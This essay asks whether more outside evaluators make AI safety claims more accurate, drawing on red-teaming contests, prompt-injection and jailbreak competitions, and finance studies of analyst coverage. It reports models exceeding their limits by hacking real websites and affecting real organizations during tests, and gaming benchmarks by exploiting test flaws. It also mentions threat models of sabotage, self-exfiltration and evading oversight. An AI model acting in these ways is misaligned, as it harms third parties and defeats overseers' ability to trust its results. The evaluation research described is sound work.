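# Does scrutiny by more evaluators make AI safety claims more accurate?

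## What AI safety claims are, who checks them, and what accuracy means

An AI safety claim is a developer's public statement about how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make these claims when they release a major model. Most readers have to take them largely on trust, because few people outside a company can see how it trained the model or what its staff noticed in testing. Some outsiders do check the claims, including nonprofit researchers, government institutes, contracted specialists, academics, and people who are paid bounties for finding flaws.

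Nobody seems to have measured whether safety claims become more accurate as more of these outsiders examine a model. A result from finance suggests that they might, because when a stock loses one of its analysts, the remaining analysts' earnings forecasts become more optimistic. The AI counterpart of analyst coverage is the evaluator count, the number of separate outside parties that have examined a model. Reasoning alone does not settle how the evaluator count affects accuracy. More evaluators should find more mistakes, but evaluators who run the same tests can all make the same mistake, and a developer that picks its evaluators can pick lenient ones. Safety claims are also harder to check than earnings forecasts, because a listed company reports its earnings every quarter, which exposes a bad forecast within months, while nobody publishes the true risk of an AI model.

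### What developers publish

Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a model and contains test results and claims about it. A risk report is longer and contains the developer's argument about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

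Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, contains both narrow and broad safety claims. One narrow claim is that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. Other claims rate how capable the model is. Anthropic judged that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The broadest claim concerns alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend), where Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low".

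Much of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the reasoning behind those few words. Its section on misalignment begins with ways a model could do grave damage, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. It then makes eight numbered claims, including that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow.

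The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, goes through the argument step by step. Anthropic equates risk with the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after mitigation. It then separates the misalignment it already knows about from unknown misalignment, which might appear across many situations or only in particular ones. For each part, the calculation is:

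risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic judged that the eight claims lead to a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) traces the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The published rating therefore combines the argument's conclusion with a margin for whatever the argument missed, and the size of that margin is a judgment call. The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it but called the company's marginal risk ratings "a function of vibes".

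### Who checks the claims

The developer's own staff check the claims first. They know the system best, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and they miss things. Mowshowitz cites an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

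A third-party evaluator is an organization or researcher outside the developer who tests a model or reviews the developer's claims. Some work under an agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. OpenAI also brings in subject experts to try a model on real tasks from their fields.

An agreement need not involve money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release without pay. METR (2026) had some information from Anthropic and access through the API, the interface that customers' software uses. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. By contrast, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was METR's own risk report, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google,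 Meta and OpenAI.

Governments also run evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and some of Anthropic's safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, it judged the science of testing too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

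Academics and bug hunters mostly test models that are already public, so they don't need an invitation from developers, but they tend to report their findings after release. Bug hunters' reports also give a skewed picture, because bounties reward finding flaws and people rarely write up searches that found none. Evaluators who want more access than the public has depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

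### Three jobs that outside assessors do

A count of evaluators groups together people who do quite different work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes this work in some detail. The three jobs that matter most here are repeating the developer's tests, testing the model by other methods, and reviewing the developer's argument.

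Repeating a test means running it again with the same prompts and the same scoring. Assessors seldom repeat every test, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can reveal programming errors, or scores that change a lot when someone rewords a prompt. It requires nearly the same version of the model and full notes on the original procedure, which are often hard to get. A rerun also doesn't check whether the test measures the right thing. If a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge when the concern is weapon-making, even a perfect replication will produce the same misleading score.

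Testing by other methods avoids that problem because the assessor chooses the test. Red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find harmful behavior or weak safeguards, do much of this testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how red-teamers at UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that kept the attack in place from one turn of a conversation to the next and reapplied it after each block. Plain prompting would have made the safeguards look stronger.

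A reviewer of the argument follows the developer's reasoning from evidence to conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and may run no tests. The amount of material reviewers can read varies a lot. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, the reviewers also had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even a reviewer with all of that would probably not notice a bug in the code that scored a test.

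Two models can have the same number of evaluators but receive very different scrutiny. If three teams all rerun the same benchmark, they check less than if one reruns it, another attacks the safeguards, and a third reads the safety argument.

### What it means for a claim to be accurate

A claim is accurate to the extent that it matches the truth. Inaccuracy can come from bias, which is error in a consistent direction, such as always understating risk, and from random error, which makes some claims too high and others too low. Over many claims, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors.

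Both bias and random error occur in AI testing. In one cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI describes, UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. Evaluators who stop at a small budget will tend to understate what a model can do, which makes a safety claim too reassuring. Bias can also overstate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Random error can arise because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and UK AISI noted that its red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

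A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Probabilities can be unbiased on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a developer gives half its models a 5% chance of having a serious flaw, when 20% of them have one, and gives the other half a 60% chance, when 45% have one. The errors cancel on average because the first estimate is 15 percentage points too low and the second is 15 points too high.

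The claim "risk is low" is hard to score by any of these standards. Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" in its sentence about alignment. The rating is based on expected harm, so a likely small disaster and an unlikely huge one could get the same rating. Catastrophes are also too rare for a developer's record to show whether its ratings are accurate. If each model had a 1% chance of causing one, twenty models in a row would still cause none about 82% of the time, and a developer that had called the risk negligible would appear to have been right. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" reflects new evidence and more doubt, but it doesn't show whether "very low" was a mistake when the company wrote it.

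Narrower claims are easier to score. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, failed to run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A claim made during those months that the classifiers covered all traffic would have been false, and the company's records could prove it.

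Stating claims as probabilities also makes their accuracy easier to check. Suppose developers publish 20 claims, each giving a 5% chance that a serious flaw will come to light within a year, and flaws come to light in four of the 20 cases. The forecasts implied one flaw on average, but the actual rate was 20%. Bad luck is a possible but weak explanation, because if the 5% figures were right and the flaws independent, four or more would appear only about 1.6% of the time. Bad luck would be a more plausible explanation for two flaws, since two or more would appear about 26% of the time.

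The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns such a record into one number. Score each outcome as 1 if a flaw appeared and 0 if not, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the claims. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Here the four flawed models contribute 0.95² each and the sixteen sound ones 0.05² each:

(4 × 0.9025 + 16 × 0.0025) / 20 = 0.1825

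A forecaster who had said 20% every time would have scored better:

(4 × 0.64 + 16 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.16

The gap of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point difference between 5% and 20%, and it measures the miscalibration. The remaining 0.16 comes from giving every model the same number. A forecaster who could tell the models apart, and said 80% for the four flawed ones and 5% for the rest, would score 0.01. Outside evaluators could therefore improve safety claims by moving the average estimate closer to the true rate of flaws, or by showing which models deserve a higher estimate than others. Flaws are found only when somebody looks, so a model with many evaluators may have more known flaws, and earn its developer a worse score, than an equally flawed model that nobody examined.

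There are three main positions on how the number of evaluators affects accuracy. The first is that adding evaluators improves accuracy, because they cancel out one another's errors and search more of the places where a flaw could be. The second is that a high count can be misleading, because evaluators copy one another and share methods, so many evaluators may provide little more evidence than a few. The third is that the count matters less than who chooses and pays the evaluators and what the developer lets them see.

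## The case for more evaluators: pooled estimates and wider search

Evaluators estimate quantities, such as how likely a model is to have a serious flaw, and search for the flaws themselves. More evaluators can help with both tasks, because an estimate can draw on everyone's work and a search succeeds if any one person finds a flaw.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose nine evaluators each estimate the probability that a model has a serious flaw, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the truth. If their errors are independent, the errors will partly cancel, and the average will usually be closer to the truth than a single estimate. The standard deviation of the average is that of one estimate divided by the square root of the number of evaluators, so averaging nine estimates reduces it from 10 points to 3.3.

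The first few outside evaluators provide most of the gain in precision. If the developer's own estimate is as good as anyone else's, adding the first outsider cuts the standard deviation of the pooled estimate from 10 points to 7.1, while adding the tenth cuts it only from 3.2 to 3.0.

Averaging does nothing about a bias that all the evaluators share. If b is the shared bias and σ is the standard deviation of each evaluator's own error, then:

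average squared error = b² + σ²/n

If every evaluator understates the risk by 5 points, perhaps because they all stop testing at the same small token budget, adding evaluators cannot bring the typical error (the square root of the formula) below 5 points. It falls from 11.2 points with one evaluator to 6.0 with nine.

Some biases are specific to one evaluator, and these tend to cancel out when estimates are averaged. METR's overestimate for GPT-5.4, for example, came from flaws in its own tests, and a group with different tests might not have made the same error. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how often evaluators make the same mistakes, which is the main point of dispute with people who doubt that adding evaluators improves accuracy.

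Averaging also requires several evaluators to put a number on the same quantity, which they seldom do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for instance, are mostly written argument. For now, the case for more evaluators rests more on wider search than on pooled estimates.

### Searching for flaws

The search argument's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. He meant that if enough people look at a program, each bug will be obvious to somebody.

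The arithmetic is simple if each evaluator has the same chance, p, of finding a particular flaw, and the evaluators work independently. All n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance that someone finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of finding the flaw (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one finds it is 65% with ten evaluators and 88% with twenty. One working jailbreak proves that the flaw exists even if every other evaluator found nothing, whereas averaging the evaluators' conclusions would dilute that result.

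Finding no flaws is also stronger evidence of safety when more evaluators have looked. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw of this kind. If one evaluator looks and finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw drops only to 18%. If ten find nothing, it drops to 8%, and if twenty find nothing, to 3%. A developer's report that "outside testers found no serious flaw" is therefore much stronger evidence if there were twenty testers than if there was one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, cautions that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have little access or few resources.

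These figures depend heavily on p, which varies a lot from flaw to flaw. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*) analyzed a ten-day contest in which 217 active players tried to break through the defenses in 11 AI challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. A second player would add almost nothing on the first task, but using five independent players instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success on the last task from about 34% to 87%.

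Unlike those players, who knew that each challenge had a goal to reach, evaluators of a new model don't know whether there is a flaw to find. Some flaws will also be much harder to find. At p = 0.01, twenty evaluators have only an 18% chance of finding the flaw, and it takes 230 to reach a 90% chance. No developer is likely to invite 230 organizations to test a model before release, which is one reason supporters of this position want bounties and public contests as well as invited specialists.

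### Estimating what everyone missed

Having more than one evaluator also makes it possible to estimate how many flaws they all missed, based on the overlap between their findings. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one evaluator finds 20 flaws in a model and a second finds 15, with 5 flaws on both lists. The second evaluator found 5 of the first one's 20, or a quarter. If that evaluator also found a quarter of all the flaws, then 15 is a quarter of the total, and the total is 60:

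estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the two know of 30 flaws (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 55:

(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (5 + 1) − 1 = 55

Both versions need strong assumptions. The two evaluators must examine the same set of flaws, so the developer must not patch the model between evaluations. One evaluator finding a flaw must not change the chance that the other finds it. Every flaw must be equally easy to find, and someone must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.

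The estimate can be far too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a model might have 100 flaws, 20 of them easy to find and 80 hard. Each of two evaluators finds an easy flaw 70% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. On average, each will find 18 flaws, and their lists will have 10 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 32. Together the evaluators have found 26 flaws, so they would conclude that about six remain, when the real number is 74. The estimate will instead be much too high if one evaluator concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, because they will find few of the same flaws.

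Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on documents whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA had each inspected requirements documents, such as a 17-page specification for a cash machine that contained 29 defects. The researchers compared the estimate from every possible group of two or more inspectors with the true number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were those that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median errors were between 5% and 16%.

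This result supports using more evaluators, because with only two or three, nobody can estimate with much confidence how many flaws remain. But it comes from short documents and experienced inspectors, and there is less evidence about how the method works in practice. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most software researchers had evaluated the method and that the field still needed experience of applying it.

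The method can also fail without any warning. Theodoro (2026) used it on AI agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, combining several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. A 95% interval should contain the true number about 95% of the time. In one set of simulated losses, it did when exact identifiers linked the records, but only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched them by what each action had done. In another test, the losses fell 20% more heavily on actions that one of the three records couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. Lists of AI flaws would face the same matching problem, since two jailbreaks that differ by a sentence could count as one flaw or as two.

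A related method needs only a record of test attempts. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and estimates what share of them the testers have found. Flaws seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. If 2,000 attempts have turned up ten flaws exactly once each, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new one is roughly 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%.

### What bug bounties and public contests have found

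Bug bounties provide some evidence on what extra searchers add. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reporting security bugs. The number of bugs found rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers would have about 2.1 times as many bugs reported. This pattern shows no sign of diminishing returns from adding researchers.

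The rate at which a program received bugs fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so after ten times as long it had dropped to about 40% of its earlier level. Each researcher also found only a limited number of bugs in any one program. Together these findings suggest that a program gains more from a newcomer than from further work by someone who has already searched it.

The 1.10 figure is an association, however, and probably overstates the benefit of adding researchers. Companies with a lot of software have more bugs to find and may also attract more researchers. If so, large programs would have many researchers and find many bugs even if each extra person added little. For a fixed piece of software, the search formula predicts that returns will eventually fall because the flaws run out.

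Public contests in attacking AI models have since drawn similar crowds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, in 44 scenarios and against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behavior the organizers targeted. The researchers then collected some of the crowd's best attacks, which a single evaluator can now reuse. When they reran these attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

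*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, three-week Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as emails and web pages. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts.

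Even the most resistant model could therefore look safe in a small test. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, an evaluator who made 100 of them would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance would be over 99%. One persistent evaluator could make 1,000 attempts, so this part of the case supports more effort as much as more evaluators.

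The straight line is weaker evidence that the crowd kept finding new flaws, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) shows that an automated search can keep producing successful attacks without finding new types. Its red-teaming program had found four types of attack at a search size of 20. Extending the search to 100 added no new types, though the number of successful attacks grew to 54. The program repeated one method, and a varied group of people might do better. Still, a contest's total of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has. Bounties can discourage repetition by paying only for new discoveries. Anthropic, for instance, offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, a single technique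 that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

The number of participants can also overstate how many people contributed substantially to the results. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues studied, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. For four of the five most widely applicable families of attack, a single participant contributed every example. A small hand-picked team would have done nearly as well if organizers could have identified those people beforehand; otherwise, it made sense to let everyone in.

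The researchers also found no clear correlation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. This is a poor test of whether more attackers help, because the number varied little, with most models having between 130 and 160. The success rate per attempt also wouldn't necessarily rise with more attackers.

Two Anthropic contests come closer to showing a larger group finding what a smaller one had missed. Both tested the company's classifiers with forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first, a private bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 183 of them actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden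 questions. Nobody managed that, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. He was disappointed by the all-or-nothing target, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second contest to the public. In about a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 in bounties, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

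The larger number of participants may not be the only reason the second contest found a universal jailbreak when the first did not. The first tested a prototype and used ten questions, while the second had eight levels, so the second may just have been easier. But the first result was less reassuring than it looked. One success among the second contest's 339 participants suggests, very roughly, that each had a 0.3% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183, the size of the first contest, would find nothing 58% of the time.

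### Knowledge that developers lack

The search formula uses the same chance of finding a flaw, p, for every evaluator, but people often argue for outside evaluators because their chances differ. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only when people write to it in Thai. If none of the developer's testers speak Thai, p is zero for each of them, and hiring more testers who don't speak it won't help, though one Thai speaker might find the flaw in an afternoon.

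Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) make this kind of argument for public red-teaming in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They write that in-house teams may be too uniform and may look for harms the developer has already listed rather than those users would name. They describe a challenge that Singapore's media regulator held in late 2024 to look for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. In another exercise, open to any adult U.S. resident, 457 people enrolled to test three AI applications.

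Neither exercise shows how much the outsiders added, because Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the outsiders' findings with those of an in-house team. The American participants were also looking for things like bad dietary advice and film spoilers, which are far from the catastrophic risks in a risk report. Outside knowledge may matter more for catastrophic risks, because few developers employ many people who have worked with dangerous pathogens or on classified cyber operations.

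The weaker claim that who searches affects what they find has better support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's membership and instructions can significantly change its results, including which risks it covers. An extra evaluator should therefore add more if their background differs from those of the people already testing.

Extra findings improve safety claims only if they reach the people who write those claims. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that developers can't find all the critical flaws in their own systems, and that outsiders bring expertise, independence and speed. But when they examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, they found the reports scattered. Organizations that receive a report do not pass it on by default. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different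 forms, and a company that never hears about it will go on making the same safety claim.

This reasoning treats each evaluator's behavior as the same however many evaluators there are. A larger group might also make each member more careful, because a rival might expose an evaluator who is too optimistic. The best evidence for that effect comes from stock analysts.

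## What happened to forecasts when stocks lost an analyst

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast how much a company will earn per share. More than twenty may follow a large company, and its annual earnings report shows how far off their forecasts were. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) used this record to study what happens when a stock loses an analyst. The forecasts became more optimistic, by about 0.15% of the share price.

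### Why forecasts lean optimistic

Investors want accurate forecasts, but companies want favorable ones, especially when they are about to sell new shares. A company can take its investment banking business elsewhere if a bank's analyst is pessimistic about its stock. Hong and Kacperczyk cite several earlier studies that found analysts were more positive about companies whose shares their own firm helped to sell. Optimism also helps an analyst's career. Hong and another economist, Jeffrey Kubik, found in 2003 that optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage.

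Hong and Kacperczyk measured the optimism of each forecast as:

bias = (forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share) / previous year's share price

They then averaged this over all the analysts who followed a stock. The mean across stocks was about 2.7%, so for a $100 share, analysts on average expected $2.70 more in earnings than the company later reported.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

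Hong and Kacperczyk first compared stocks that had many analysts with stocks that had few, to test whether having more analysts makes forecasts less biased. They used larger companies, which had about 21 analysts on average. After they adjusted for characteristics such as size and profitability, having one fewer analyst was associated with at most 2 basis points more bias. When they also adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the relationship disappeared.

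These figures are hard to interpret because analysts choose which stocks to follow, and they tend to avoid stocks they have nothing good to say about. An exciting company may attract many enthusiastic analysts, whose optimistic forecasts could hide any benefit of competition. Analysts may also follow an obscure stock only when they are very excited about it, which would make forecasts for stocks with few analysts look biased for reasons unrelated to a lack of rivals. Tracking the same company over time doesn't solve the problem, since analysts often drop a stock when it starts to do badly.

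### Fifteen mergers

Hong and Kacperczyk used mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment, because mergers change the number of analysts covering a stock for reasons unrelated to the stock itself. If both firms have an analyst who follows the same oil company, the merged firm usually needs only one of them.

For example, Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, after a bond-trading scandal left Kidder in trouble. Together the two firms had 101 analysts, and their coverage overlapped on 234 stocks. A year later the merged firm had 57 analysts, only nine of them from Kidder. The scandal was unrelated to whether forecasts for those 234 companies were too high.

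Hong and Kacperczyk found 15 suitable mergers between 1980 and 2005. Both merging firms had followed 948 of the same stocks, and because some stocks were involved in more than one merger, this gave 1,656 cases. To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers sorted other stocks into 81 groups by size, ratio of book value to market value, past returns and number of analysts. They compared each affected stock with the group most like it:

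effect = (affected stock after − before) − (matched group after − before)

The affected stocks lost an average of 1.02 analysts relative to their matched groups. The bias of the mean forecast rose by 13 basis points (the paper's introduction gives 15), and that of the median forecast rose by 16. On a $100 share, this adds about 15 cents to the usual bias of $2.70. The increase is small, but it is six to seven times the increase in the simple comparison. The estimates are not very precise, since the 13-point increase is statistically significant only at the 10% level and the 16-point increase at the 5% level.

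Hong and Kacperczyk repeated the calculation without any analysts from the merging firms, because those firms might have fired their more pessimistic analysts, which would raise the average without anyone changing their forecasts. Bias among the remaining analysts still rose, by 11 basis points for the mean and 12 for the median, both significant at the 5% level. These analysts were following the same companies as before, so this is the study's best evidence that losing a rival changes how people forecast.

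Other checks support the result. The companies' actual earnings did not change relative to the matched groups, so the extra bias came from higher forecasts. Stocks that only one of the merging firms had followed showed almost no change in coverage or bias. Mean bias rose after 12 of the 15 mergers. If rises and falls were equally likely and the mergers were independent, at least 12 rises would happen only about 1.8% of the time. The shift seems to have come mainly from analysts who had previously been unbiased.

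The effect was much larger for stocks that had few analysts to begin with:

| Analysts before the merger | Rise in bias, mean forecast (basis points) | Rise in bias, median forecast (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 78 | 96 |
| 6 to 20 | 17 | 20 |
| More than 20 | 3 | 7 |

For stocks with five or fewer analysts, losing one raised the bias by more than a quarter of its typical level. The size of this rise is very uncertain, since the 95% interval around the estimate of 78 runs from about 7 to about 149. For stocks with more than twenty analysts, the rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

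### Why losing a rival might matter

Hong and Kacperczyk discuss two explanations from earlier work on the news media. One is that a larger group is more likely to include somebody whom the company cannot influence. If that person publishes bad news, the others can hardly keep ignoring it. Suppose each analyst has a 10% chance of being this independent. The chance of having at least one independent analyst falls from 41% to 34% when the group shrinks from five to four, but only from 89% to 88% when it shrinks from 21 to 20. This fits the pattern in the table.

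The other explanation is that influencing everyone becomes more expensive as the group grows. If five analysts know a company is in trouble and all keep quiet, the first to speak will have the story alone, which might be worth $1 million in fame and new clients. To prevent that, the company has to make silence worth at least $1 million to each analyst, or $5 million in total. With twenty analysts, it would need $20 million. In practice the company is more likely to offer banking business or good relations with management than a bribe, but the total it must offer still rises with the number of analysts.

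The paper's main example is Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer, a lower-tier brokerage. On October 31, 2007, she published a report arguing that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its subprime mortgage holdings. Other analysts then began to report the same bad news, and Whitney became famous enough to start her own firm. Her case illustrates both explanations, since she was independent and the reward for speaking alone was large. But more than twenty analysts followed Citibank and the others had not reported the problem, so having many analysts did not guarantee an early warning.

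Data on analysts' careers give the independence explanation some further support. Optimism was more strongly linked to promotion, meaning a move to a larger brokerage, among analysts who followed stocks that few analysts covered. Hong and Kacperczyk estimate that this link weakens as coverage rises and disappears when about 24 analysts cover a stock. They interpret this pattern as a sign that companies try harder to influence analysts when there are only a few. However, this result is a correlation, because too few analysts changed jobs around the mergers for Hong and Kacperczyk to use the natural experiment.

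A small group of analysts might also tacitly agree to keep quiet. If two or three could do this easily, losing one of them would change little, and the effect should be largest for stocks with a moderate number of analysts. Hong and Kacperczyk instead found the largest effect among stocks with the fewest analysts. But that group combines stocks with two to five analysts, so the result doesn't rule out collusion between two.

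Competition could also make bias worse. In 2005 the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer argued that news outlets may cater to readers who want to hear what they already believe. If half of a company's investors love it and half distrust it, a new analyst could win clients by agreeing with either group. Adding analysts would then give investors more slants to choose from without pushing analysts to be accurate.

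The merger results suggest that the pressure toward honesty outweighed any such catering among stock analysts, perhaps partly because investors lose money when they act on a bad forecast. A newspaper reader who enjoys a slanted story usually loses no money, though competition seems to have helped with newspapers too. Hong and Kacperczyk cite research on 19th-century American newspapers, many of which had received money from political patrons. Late in the century, cheap newsprint brought in competitors, and objective reporting became more profitable.

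### Accuracy and company reporting

Hong and Kacperczyk's study is mainly about bias, which is only one part of accuracy. Across the affected stocks, bias averaged about 2.8% of the share price, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a typical error of about 4.2% of the share price. Adding 13 basis points of bias raises that error by only about 0.1 percentage points if the standard deviation stays the same.

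Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli (2013) examined forecast accuracy directly in *Does the scope of the sell-side analyst industry matter?* They counted the analysts in each of 24 industry groups and used 52 brokerage mergers and closures to identify losses. They excluded companies whose own number of analysts had just changed, so any effect had to spill over from elsewhere in the industry. When an industry lost one analyst, the average forecast error for the remaining companies rose by about 2.8%, and optimistic bias rose by about 2.6%.

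One possible reason is that analysts learn from one another's work. A report on Apple can help an analyst forecast Samsung's earnings. Merkley and colleagues found that newcomers to an industry were no more accurate than the analysts already there, which suggests that newcomers improved other people's forecasts. In the published version, Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli (2017) also report spillovers, in addition to the effects on the company that gains or loses an analyst.

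This effect is surprisingly large. The whole market had between 2,000 and about 3,200 analysts, or roughly a hundred per industry group, so losing one analyst, or about 1% of an industry's total, seems to have increased errors by almost 3%. Market downturns could explain part of the increase, because analyst numbers also fall then and earnings may be harder to predict. The researchers adjusted for returns, volatility and economic activity, but this may not fully remove the influence of downturns.

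Losing an analyst can also affect a company's own financial reporting. Irani and Oesch (2013) studied this in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, using 13 of the brokerage mergers. They looked at accruals, the accounting adjustments that make up the difference between a company's reported earnings and its cash flow. Managers have some discretion over accruals and can use it to make a year look better than it was. Irani and Oesch estimated each company's normal accruals from those of others in its industry, and treated a large gap between normal and actual accruals as a sign of poor reporting.

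After the mergers, the affected companies lost about 1.1 analysts relative to other companies, and the unexplained part of their accruals grew by about 12% of a standard deviation. The effect was concentrated in companies with fewer analysts and in those whose managers were well protected from shareholders and takeovers. Well-governed companies showed little or no change, so analysts seem to matter most where other oversight is weak. A simple regression was again misleading because it linked more analysts to slightly worse reporting.

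Scrutiny can also have unwanted effects. In another paper, Irani and Oesch found that managers whose companies lost an analyst manipulated accruals more but did less "real earnings management", changing the business itself to improve short-term results, for example by cutting research spending. Pressure from analysts had apparently encouraged managers to make such changes.

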